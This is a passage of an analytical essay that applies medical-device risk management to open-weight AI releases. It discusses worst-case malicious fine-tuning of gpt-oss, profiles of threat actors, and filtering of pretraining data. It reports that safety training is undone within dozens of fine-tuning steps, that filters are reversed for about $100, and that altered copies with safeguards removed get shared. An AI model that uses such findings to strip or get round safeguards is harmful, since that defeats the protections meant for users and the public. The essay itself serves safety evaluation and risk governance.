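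Panda, Kundra and colleagues (2021) write in *Inadvertent Intravenous Administration of Milk in Postoperative Intensive Care Unit* that hospitals often attribute misconnections to human error rather than to the device. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA was also concerned that people were misreporting misconnections as medication errors. A manufacturer looking for reports about its own product would therefore find few.

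The connector standard came out of a European task group set up in 1997. The group treated a wrong connection as a fault and applied an existing principle of device engineering, that a single fault should not create an unacceptable risk. It recommended reserving the Luer connector for veins and hypodermic syringes and designing new fittings, for other applications, that would not join to it or to each other. The ISO 80369 series now specifies fittings for breathing equipment, feeding tubes, inflatable limb cuffs, lines near the spine and lines into veins.

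A company could sometimes fix its own product once it knew about an accident. FDA's *Examples of Medical Device Misconnections* describes a patient who died after the air pump for an anti-embolism stocking was connected to an IV line. The pump's tubing can no longer connect to an IV line. A feeding tube is harder to change because it has to fit other companies' syringes and bags, so a maker that changed the fitting on its own could be left with a tube that few hospitals could use. In Relias Media's *New Sentinel Event Alert targets tubing misconnections*, an engineer recalls that makers' worries about cost helped to stop an earlier attempt at a shared system.

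Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new feeding connectors, even with a standard. The FDA recommended the connectors but did not require them (ECRI, 2015). In 2024, the trade association estimated that Europe had almost completely converted, but the United States was only a little over 60% converted.

Published weights resemble the Luer connector more than the feeding tube, because people can attach them to almost anything. ISO acknowledges that nobody can fully assess the risk of a wrong connection until the connector is part of a device, so it offers the intended applications only as recommendations. Device practice therefore already accepts that a component's designer may leave some of the hazard analysis to a later maker. Connectors are an easier case, however, because engineers can compare a handful of shapes pair by pair, and decades of accidents have shown which wrong connections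 are the most dangerous. A releaser has no list of everything its model might connect to, and far fewer years of accidents to learn from.

### Hazards in the weights and hazards in the setting

The feeding tube case suggests a way to divide the work. Some hazards come with the weights, and a releaser could find them with only the model and a computer. They include wrong answers, bias against some groups of people, dangerous knowledge, and behaviour that shifts after further training for an ordinary purpose. Other hazards arise when someone deploys the model, for example without a human check, in a language nobody has tested, or with access to other software.

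An invented example shows how well-meant further training could lead to an injury:

1. A releaser trains its model to tell anyone who may have taken an overdose to get medical help at once, and confirms that it does.
2. A pharmacy chain trains its copy on thousands of short, cheerful replies about opening hours and repeat prescriptions. None of them mentions overdoses.
3. The extra training weakens the earlier behaviour. The chain tests only customer service questions, so it doesn't notice.
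4. One evening a customer writes that she has taken twice the recommended dose of paracetamol for three days and feels sick.
5. The chatbot replies that nausea is common and suggests talking to a pharmacist in the morning.

The hazardous situation is that a woman who may be poisoned believes she can wait. The harm is liver damage that earlier treatment could have prevented. Although the releaser could not have predicted the pharmacy's use of its model, it could have trained copies of the model on a few harmless datasets before release, repeated its safety tests and found that the behaviour was fragile.

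A second invented sequence depends on the setting:

1. A hospital connects a model to its booking system, so that it can read patients' messages and change appointments. A clerk approves each change.
2. After an uneventful month, the hospital drops the clerk's approval to save time.
3. A woman waiting for a biopsy asks, in Tigrinya, whether to stop taking her tablets beforehand. Nobody has tested the model in Tigrinya.
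4. The model misreads her question as a request to cancel, and cancels the biopsy.
5. The hospital's system sends her a confirmation in English, which she cannot read.

The hazardous situation is that a patient who may have cancer has lost her appointment, and neither she nor anyone at the hospital has noticed. The harm is a late diagnosis and a more advanced tumour.

A hazard can belong partly to the weights and partly to the setting. The releaser could have tested the model in Tigrinya and published the result, so the misreading is partly a hazard of the weights. But the releaser could not have known that a hospital would let the model cancel appointments, or that the clerk would be gone in the second month. With the clerk in place, the misreading would probably have been only a nuisance. IMDRF asks whether the software creates a single point of failure and whether the user has time to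 review its output. Answering those questions would expose the problem, but only the hospital or its supplier can answer them.

A releaser can test for hazards that come from the weights and record the results. When hazards depend on the setting, it can at best describe the conditions that create them, such as letting the model act without approval, and hope that an integrator reads the description.

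### Describing the people who mean harm

Dangerous knowledge in a model leads to harm only if someone acts on it. A hazard entry such as "helps people make biological weapons" doesn't describe who those people are or what help they need. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing them before anyone tests the model. Each attribute has four or five levels, 29 in all. The table shows Zhang's ratings of two imaginary cases, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology and a criminal group of five.

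| Attribute | What it describes | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in running, extending and altering AI models | Intermediate | Advanced |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI | Educated | Aware of the main concepts |
| Organisational capacity | Size and structure of the group | Alone | Small, with an informal leader |
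| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access they already have | Shared university laboratory | Dedicated infrastructure |
| Financial capacity | What they can afford to buy | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | How long they will pursue the goal | One to six months | One day to one week |

The researcher and the criminals might both pass for "moderately capable" attackers, but they would want different help. The researcher already knows the science and might use a model to plan and organise the work. Zhang suggests testing this by giving planning tasks to participants with real expertise, since a biology quiz wouldn't measure that kind of help. The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up their research on them. With a profile of each attacker, the releaser can record in the risk file which events in a sequence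 the attacker can already bring about and which depend on the model.

Most developers are less specific. Zhang collected descriptions of attackers from 12 developers' safety policies. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a small AI company, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker. Zhang adds that the main developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

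The levels are harder to apply than they look. Zhang says the researcher has minimal experience beyond basic consumer interfaces, but rates them "intermediate", the level for people who run their own models. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but get the level for people who own it. The researcher's rating matters especially for open weights, because someone who can run a downloaded copy can avoid the monitoring that comes with a hosted model.

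Choosing which profiles to test also takes judgement, because the six attributes allow 12,500 combinations and a releaser can test only a few. Zhang bases some of the levels on evidence from past attacks, such as a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Past attackers did not have capable AI models, and Zhang includes short time horizons partly because AI may speed up attacks.

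The attributes also measure only attackers' capabilities, leaving out their motives and number. Zhang limits the scheme to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which excludes most everyday abuse. A man who uses a model to make fake intimate images of his former partner could score at or near the bottom on all six attributes. He is dangerous because he knows her, has her photographs and can send the results to her friends. To cover this kind of abuse, a releaser would need an attribute for the attacker's relationship to the victim.

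### Hazards these methods would still miss

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. For open weights, this is partly because some hazards do not yet exist when the model is tested. People may later connect the model to new software, merge it with another model or discover a way of prompting it that nobody had tried. The releaser can foresee that people will do these things but not which ones will be dangerous.

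Other hazards are hard to identify because the accidents they cause look like user error. If a doctor signs a discharge letter that a model drafted with the wrong dose, the hospital may well record it as the doctor's error, much as hospitals blamed staff for misconnected tubes. The next releaser to search for accidents involving similar models will then miss this one.

The method also works poorly for harms that build up without a distinct accident. Suppose thousands of small employers use derivatives of the same model to sort job applications, and the model slightly underrates people who took time off to care for relatives. Each employer rejects a few more of these people than it otherwise would, too few to notice, and the applicants don't know why they were rejected. A releaser might find the bias if it thought to test for it, but simulated use at one employer would probably look normal,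 and there would be no accident report.

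## Estimating risk without knowing the setting

The releaser of an open-weight model can often identify a hazard and measure the model's failure rate without knowing how often people are harmed.

### One model in three settings

Take a model that answers questions about drug doses. All the figures in this example are illustrative. A wrong answer injures a patient only if nobody catches it and the wrong dose then does damage, so

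harm per answer = error rate × share of errors not caught × P2.

P1, the probability of the hazardous situation (here, a patient taking a wrong dose), is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors not caught. P2, the probability that the wrong dose injures the patient, is 1% in every row of the table.

| Setting | Error rate | Errors caught | Injuries per million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
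| Hospital where a pharmacist checks each answer | 2% | 95% | 10 |
| Phone app with no check | 2% | None | 200 |
| Phone app with no check, in an untested language | 8% | None | 800 |

In the hospital, the risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 10 injuries per million answers. With the same weights, the risk is 20 times higher without the pharmacist, and 4 times higher again in the untested language.

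The releaser can estimate the error rate by asking the model dose questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. If 10 out of 500 answers are wrong, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. For the phone app, that means 100 to 360 injuries per million answers. The estimate also holds only for the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists adjustable reasoning effort and web search among the features of its open-weight models, and an integrator's choice of either could change the error rate. Patients may also leave out facts that the test questions always include, such as their weight or a kidney disease.

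The share of errors caught depends on who reads the answers. A releaser could ask pharmacists to check the model's work, but pharmacists who know they are in a study will probably be more careful than those at the end of a night shift. The result would not apply to a patient using the model alone. P2, the probability that a hazardous situation leads to harm, depends on the drug and the patient. A clinical pharmacologist could estimate it for a particular drug in a typical adult, but the releaser doesn't know which drugs people will ask about.

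The releaser also doesn't know how many answers the model will give. At 1,000 answers a day, the hospital would injure about one person every 100 days. At a million answers a day, the phone app would injure 200 people every day. Download counts don't help much, because one download could serve a single hobbyist or a national pharmacy chain.

Averages can also mislead because the factors may not be independent. Suppose one question in ten concerns a child, the model gets 11% of those questions wrong, and a wrong dose injures 5.5% of children. For adults, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. Averaged over all questions, the error rate is still 2% and P2 is still 1%. But the phone app would cause 650 injuries per million answers, not 200, because more than half of the errors would affect children, who are more likely to be injured by a wrong dose.

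A releaser who doesn't know the setting can still work backwards from an acceptable injury rate to the share of errors that staff must catch. If a hospital can accept 50 injuries per million answers, and 1% of uncaught errors cause an injury, then at an error rate of 2% its staff must catch at least 75% of the errors. At 8%, they must catch about 94%. The releaser still won't know whether anyone catches them, but the hospital gets a target that it can test.

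### When device makers cannot estimate a probability

Device makers often cannot estimate the probability of harm either, and ISO's guidance then lets them judge the risk by severity alone. As the lung cancer tool showed, this can make a whole product look unacceptable. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model. Bad advice about a drug, a gas boiler or a car's brakes can kill someone, so nearly every capable model would get the top rating, and the rating would not help the releaser decide which hazard to work on first.

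ISO advises makers to concentrate on preventing systematic faults, which come from design mistakes, instead of estimating their probability. It reasons that measuring how often such faults occur takes a lot of data and that engineers have not agreed on a method for calculating it. The advice suits one of ISO's examples, a fuse with the wrong rating, because a second engineer can check the specification.

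Skipping the risk estimate suits a language model less well. Nobody knows how to build a model that never gets a dose wrong, so a releaser could not rely on prevention instead. Measurement is also easier than it is for most devices, since a releaser can ask a model 100,000 dose questions without endangering anyone. But the releaser lacks a sample of the questions people will really ask.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical device software, is blunter. It requires makers to assume that their software will fail when they classify it by the harm it could do. Only P2 and safeguards outside the software can then lower the estimate. With an error rate of 100%, the dose example gives 500 injuries per million answers in the hospital and 10,000 for the phone app. These numbers are not forecasts, but the rule makes the maker consider what protects the patient when the software is wrong.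 In the hospital that is the pharmacist, and the phone app has no such protection. A releaser, unlike a device maker, cannot specify a pharmacist's check in its instructions and design the product around it.

Security flaws need different treatment because a device's failure rate in normal use does little to predict whether someone will attack it. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers rate a security flaw by its exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use it, rather than by the probability of an attack.

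For a releaser, the counterpart of exploitability would be the money, skill and time someone needs to remove a model's safeguards or extend its abilities. This fits open weights better than the other rules do, because the releaser can measure it without knowing who the attacker is. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, though. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure what an attack requires in several units, including training steps, computing power and effort, and that results are hard to compare. Exploitability also doesn't apply to the dose example, which involves no attacker.

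### The power morcellator

A maker's probability estimate can also be badly wrong. A power morcellator cuts tissue into pieces small enough to come out through a small incision. Surgeons used it to remove the uterus or fibroids, which are noncancerous growths in the uterus. If an apparent fibroid is really a cancer, the morcellator can spread it inside the patient's body.

When the FDA cleared the first power morcellator in 1991, it knew that the device could spread cancerous tissue, according to *Cancer Risk Led FDA to Warn Against Certain Uses of Power Morcellators* (2017), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The FDA considered the risk low because the information it had suggested that few women with apparent fibroids had a hidden cancer. By 2014 it had cleared 25 submissions for these devices, each after comparing the new device with one already on the market, which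 gave it little reason to look at the cancer rate again.

In December 2013, news media reported that a morcellator was thought to have spread a woman's hidden cancer, and the FDA began to receive reports of such injuries. It then analysed the available data and estimated that about 1 in 350 women having surgery for presumed fibroids had a hidden uterine sarcoma, a cancer with a poor prognosis. According to FDA (2017), older sources had quoted much lower rates, some as low as 1 in 10,000.

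In a risk file, the rate of hidden cancer would be one factor in P1. This rate depends on the patients, so testing the blade would not have revealed it. The morcellators that spread cancer were working as designed.

The FDA warned against using morcellators in most fibroid surgery in April 2014. That November it recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, and labelling that ruled the device out for women around or past menopause and for those whose surgeon could remove the tissue whole. The FDA's William Maisel said that most patients had safer options, though he thought the device might still suit a small number of women who wanted to keep their uterus (Johnson, 2014, *FDA strengthens warning on device linked to cancer (Update)*). All the manufacturers still selling morcellators added the boxed warning, and by November 2016, 14 of the 25 morcellators were no longer on the American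 market, according to GAO. Since February 2020 the FDA has recommended using them only in carefully chosen patients and with a containment system that keeps the cut tissue from spreading (FDA, 2020).

The FDA's estimate held up in 2017, when the agency reviewed 23 newer studies and put the rate between about 1 in 225 and 1 in 580. But among women over 60, the rate approached 2% to 3%, roughly seven to ten times the average. In the dose example, an acceptable overall figure likewise hides a group at much higher risk, the users of the untested language.

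P2 remained much less certain. Several studies linked morcellation to earlier cancer recurrence or lower survival, while one found the same three-year survival, 93.8%, with and without it. All the studies were retrospective, and many were small. The FDA acted anyway, which seems right, since the harm was severe and most women could have a different operation. A regulator or maker doesn't always need estimates of both probabilities to make a decision.

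The correction was possible because researchers could count the cancers found among a known number of women who had the surgery. The FDA points out that the injury reports alone could not give a rate, which was also true of the misconnected feeding tubes. A releaser usually has even less information than those reports provide.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Hospital records would not help estimate the risk of deliberate misuse, because attackers do not keep similar records for researchers to count. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded person could make the model.

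In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open-weight models estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Anyone can train that behaviour away, so the researchers made a copy of the larger gpt-oss model that hardly ever refused, then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

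OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on the hardest puzzles, within the margin of error |
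| Against o3 | One point ahead on one internal test and behind on the rest; similar on outside tests | Level or behind |
| Against the open-weight models | Generally ahead, often by small margins | Not compared |
| Against human experts | Ahead on long written answers, behind at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline |

The released version scored zero on the written-answer test because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A releaser that had tested only the version it planned to publish would therefore have recorded no ability.

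The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model already answered the test questions without refusing, and most of its failures were general ones, such as poor time management or stopping too early. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could break into a simulated computer network without hints.

The researchers also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set. An attacker searching a copy of source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The same capability score can therefore mean different risks in different settings.

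Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability people could already obtain, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI considered this when it decided to release the model.

The study estimates an upper limit on what one kind of attacker could get out of one model, in two fields, using mid-2025 methods. It does not cover fraud, fake intimate images or wrong doses. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may be too low because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and an attacker might teach the model some of the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated those models' worst case. This error is cautious because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

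METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and sent OpenAI 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including two of the six that called for additional tests. The review was limited because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published, and because OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

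One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for a "High" rating, and OpenAI met it only in part. OpenAI told METR that it had registered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them, so nobody outside the company could check what score would have stopped the release. A device maker doesn't have to publish its criteria either, but an inspector can ask to see them.

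METR also notes that OpenAI's assumptions left out a plausible route to harm. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could retrain the model for its own purposes and publish the result, which someone else could then misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about safeguards. If one professional team removes them and uploads the altered copy, people with no technical skill can download it and use it directly. An attacker profile therefore has to describe the most capable person willing to share their work, as well as the person who causes the harm.

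The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on a changing target and on the company's internal framework, without external oversight. The criticism about oversight is slightly unfair, given METR's review and the outside biology tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, although neither organisation had the power to stop the release. The think tank also notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting a comparable evaluation.

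### Few developers test the worst case

Researchers now broadly agree that anyone releasing an open-weight model should run tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious retraining. But Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

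*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field more systematically for RAND, a research organisation. It argues that developers designed most existing evaluations for closed models, which have different risk factors, and proposes four evaluation approaches proportional to the risks of open weights. Of the 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026, only one fulfilled all four, and most fulfilled none. Some developers may run tests they don't publish, so actual practice could be a little better, but integrators can only use results they have access to.

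Tse and colleagues, of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, propose matching the testing to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpassed them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level would get standardised tests, and one well below would need only simplified checks. This is sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, where a weak model adds little risk. It suits the dose example badly, because a weak model may give more wrong doses than a strong one.

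Releasers who test the worst case still have to decide what it is. Casper and colleagues explain that most studies have looked at further training, although people can also alter a model in other ways, such as by merging or compressing it. Small choices about how to retrain can change the result, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Two releasers could therefore each report a worst case after testing quite different things. Casper and colleagues also worry that, without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on a particular evaluation.

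The results also become outdated quickly. The Decoder reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

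OpenAI's cybersecurity findings from 2025 are not evidence about newer models. The weights of gpt-oss have not changed, but an attacker today could use them with better tools than the ones OpenAI tested. The attacker could also download a stronger model instead, so the choice to publish gpt-oss matters less than it did.

### Whether a worst case is an estimate of risk

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a worst-case capability, which includes neither, is not a risk. ISO similarly warns that the probability of a hardware fault is not the probability of harm. Wallace and colleagues do not treat worst-case capability as risk, and they describe their results as one input to a wider judgement about the release.

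Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of completing an attack, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If 10 novices try, the expected number of extra completed attacks is 0.01, and if 1,000 try, it is one. A capability test might help estimate the change in each person's chance, but it cannot show how many people will try. Tse and colleagues therefore weigh capability together with the environment in which people use the model, the people who might cause harm, and society's ability to withstand that harm. They give no formula for combining these four factors and recommend an overall judgement.

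Nevertheless, part of the worst-case approach is useful for estimating risk. Suppose 10,000 people try to remove a model's safeguards and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and that person can share the result with everyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but one highly motivated person may be enough. It is therefore reasonable to assume that someone will remove them, much as IEC 62304 assumes that software will fail, and then to ask what else could prevent harm. For a device, that might be a pharmacist or a cut-off switch that the maker has specified. For an open-weight model, it might be the difficulty of obtaining materials or a bank's fraud checks. The releaser doesn't control these barriers and can't easily measure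 them.

This kind of test also can't provide a true upper bound. Tse and colleagues describe simulated attacks as giving a tighter upper bound than ordinary tests do, but a test records only the best that its testers managed, so the real worst case could be higher. It could also take a form that nobody tested. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which no measure of the open model's own abilities would reveal.

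Even if a releaser had a true upper bound, it might be too high to be useful. In the dose example, the bound is 10,000 injuries per million answers, which assumes that every answer is wrong and nobody checks. The bound is the same for an excellent model and a terrible one, so it cannot help a hospital choose between them or show the releaser whether an improvement has worked.

A low bound is much more informative than a high one. If a retrained model still cannot do something dangerous, the releaser has good reason to worry less about it, at least until methods improve. OpenAI's study was useful to the company largely because the result was below o3's. OpenAI could not have estimated from a high result how many people would be hurt, but it would still have had a reason to hold back, since a release is irreversible and the harm could be enormous.

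As models improve, more capability tests will produce high results. Zhang cites an example from February 2026, when Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold. A releaser with a result like that cannot determine the risk by running more capability tests. It would also have to estimate how many people want to cause such harm and what other obstacles they face, and it has much less evidence about either.

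For everyday harms, a range with stated conditions is more useful than a worst-case estimate. Tse and colleagues recommend that releasers report the extra uncertainty in their estimates. In the dose example, the entry could read "10 to 800 injuries per million answers" and list the error rate, language and checking assumed for each figure. An integrator could replace these assumptions with measurements from its own wards.

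## Risk controls that still work after release

Once a releaser has estimated a risk, even as a wide range, it has to decide how to reduce it. ISO 14971's order of preference is safe design, then protective measures, then information for safety, which reflects how much each kind of control depends on other people. A design that keeps live electrical parts out of reach doesn't depend on users doing anything right. A cover protects people only while it stays on, and a warning label works only if each user reads it, understands it and acts on it. A maker can combine these controls, but it should not rely on a label when changing the design is practicable.

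A control can pass the standard's check that it is in place but fail the check that it works, as when nurses prop open a machine's cover because the machine overheats.

### Cleaning instructions for duodenoscopes

A duodenoscope is a flexible, lighted tube that doctors pass through the mouth and stomach to treat problems in the pancreas and bile ducts. American doctors use duodenoscopes in more than 500,000 procedures a year. Hospitals clean and reuse most of them, and tissue or fluid left inside can infect the next patient. To prevent this, manufacturers relied on hospitals to follow cleaning instructions, which count as information for safety in ISO's order of risk controls.

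In the autumn of 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the FDA that duodenoscopes might be spreading drug-resistant bacteria. According to FDA's *Infections Associated with Reprocessed Duodenoscopes*, patients were becoming infected even though staff had followed the reprocessing instructions. Reports of infections peaked at 250 in 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duodenoscope contamination rates higher than expected, says FDA*.

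In October 2015 the FDA ordered Fujifilm, Olympus and Pentax, the three companies that sold the scopes in the United States, to measure contamination in working hospitals. In 2018 it sent all three warning letters because they had not provided enough data. ECRI (2018) reported that the studies' designers had assumed a contamination rate below 0.4%, but the interim rate for the bacteria of most concern, such as *E. coli*, was 3%. The completed studies of Olympus and Pentax scopes found these bacteria in 4.1% to 6.6% of samples, according to MedTech Dive.

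At 500,000 procedures a year, a contamination rate of 0.4% would mean 2,000 procedures with a contaminated scope, and a rate of 5% would mean 25,000. These figures concern P1, the chance of exposure. P2, the chance that an exposed patient becomes ill, seems to be low, although hospitals probably don't report every infection.

The FDA also ordered studies of whether staff could follow the instructions. Results from Fujifilm and Olympus suggested that staff often had difficulty understanding them and could not complete the cleaning (FDA, 2019). The instructions therefore failed some patients whether or not staff followed them. Both problems came partly from the scope's design, in which a cap glued around the tip made the crevices underneath hard to reach.

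The FDA concluded that the best solution was a design that made cleaning easier, more effective or unnecessary. The manufacturers began selling scopes with disposable caps, other companies introduced fully disposable scopes, and the FDA asked hospitals to switch. In a Fujifilm model with a disposable part, 1.1% of samples contained high-concern bacteria, compared with 4% to 6% for similar older models, according to the FDA's *Use Duodenoscopes with Innovative Designs to Enhance Safety* (2022). This result came almost nine years after the first warning.

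### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

The scope manufacturers could still withdraw their old scopes when the instructions proved inadequate. A releaser cannot recall published weights, so it has more to gain from controls built in before release. The closest equivalent to safe design is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested training-data filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers searched the training documents for terms common in papers on biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a second model to review the flagged documents in the last phase of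 training, so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Such tests can mislead because always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which a model judges each answer without seeing the others, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

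They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training, each a small update to the weights, which was more than ten times what models protected by other methods withstood. Further training on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the other methods. This matters for cases like the pharmacy chatbot, where an integrator weakens a safeguard without meaning to.

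Filtering did not help when someone supplied the missing information. In an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. This is a serious limit because integrators often connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues think the added danger may be small, because a person who can search could read the passage without the model. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, are less sure, because human experts search better than novices and a model that already knows a subject might also find more. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

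Two later studies suggest that filtering has a larger effect on bigger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, ended up about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of about 30.

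Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtered models were worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, while their performance on other proteins barely changed. In the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, most of this decline came from one family of viruses, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference.

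The protein filter was also cheap to reverse. With suitable data, restoring the largest model's lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost less than $100, again with suitable data.

The data may be the harder part to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they expect genuinely dangerous material to be harder to assemble. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort an attacker would need. This obstacle is weaker for protein models because biologists share sequences openly.

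Filtering training data only partly meets ISO's idea of safe design. Someone who downloads the model and asks a dangerous question will not get a good answer, and an integrator will not restore the knowledge by accident. But a skilled person who has the missing data can undo the filtering for about $100, so against that person it is closer to a protective measure.

Filtering training data also suits only some hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A model needs no rare facts to write a scam email or an insult, so there is no small set of documents to remove. Casper and colleagues point out that implementation matters too. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, and it is hard to say why because developers seldom publish how much they removed.

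Hacking skill may be especially hard to filter out. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so any filtering of the base model's data would have affected both, yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of writing attacks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to later training and calls the new ability "emergent". That description is only partly convincing, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws. Leaving out that practice would have been a safe-design choice, though it would probably have made the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

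### Controls that a user can remove

Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is a protective measure like the cover on a machine. It comes with the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets it. But Casper and colleagues report that people have consistently undone even the best methods within dozens of steps of further training. No method has lasted more than several hundred steps when tested by researchers other than its developers. The figure of 10,000 steps for filtered data comes from the researchers who built the filter, so it may also fall when others test it.

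Some developers use "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after the model has acquired it. Tse and colleagues conclude that this tends to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it. Methods whose effects last longer usually reduce the model's fluency and general knowledge.

The two checks in ISO 14971, that a risk control is in place and that it works, give very different results for safety training. A releaser can easily confirm that the training is in the published version by asking the model harmful questions. Confirming that it works requires someone to try to remove it, and even a good result holds only for the methods they tried. Tse and colleagues warn that common evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are. The device industry had a similar problem when some companies promoted test strips for checking whether staff had cleaned a duodenoscope properly.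 The FDA told hospitals not to use the strips because it had never evaluated whether they worked for this purpose.

A releaser can also publish a separate filter model that screens user inputs and the main model's outputs. Anyone running the weights can leave the filter out. Tse and colleagues, drawing on AISI's 2025 advice on open-weight models, say it still prevents some accidental misuse, discourages unskilled abusers and gives integrators a starting point for their own safeguards.

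How much these weaknesses matter depends on whether the person holding the weights wants the control. A hospital has good reason to keep a filter that blocks dangerous dose advice, so the releaser should worry more about the hospital forgetting the filter or accidentally weakening the safety training than about deliberate removal. A fraudster will remove both. It would therefore help if each control's entry in the file named the people it is meant to constrain, since "safety training applied" could be adequate for the hospital and nearly worthless for the fraudster.

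Licences and usage guides count as information for safety. A licence can give the releaser a legal claim against a company that breaks it, but it does little to stop an anonymous user, and derivative models are often released without its restrictions. A usage guide is more useful to an honest integrator because it can warn, for example, that nobody has tested the model in Tigrinya or that the model should not change appointments without approval.

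The duodenoscope studies suggest a way to check whether such a guide works. A releaser could give it to a few developers before release, ask them to build a small product, and see which warnings they miss. This would cost little compared with training a model, but it would not cover the many people who never open the guide.

### Releasing a model in stages

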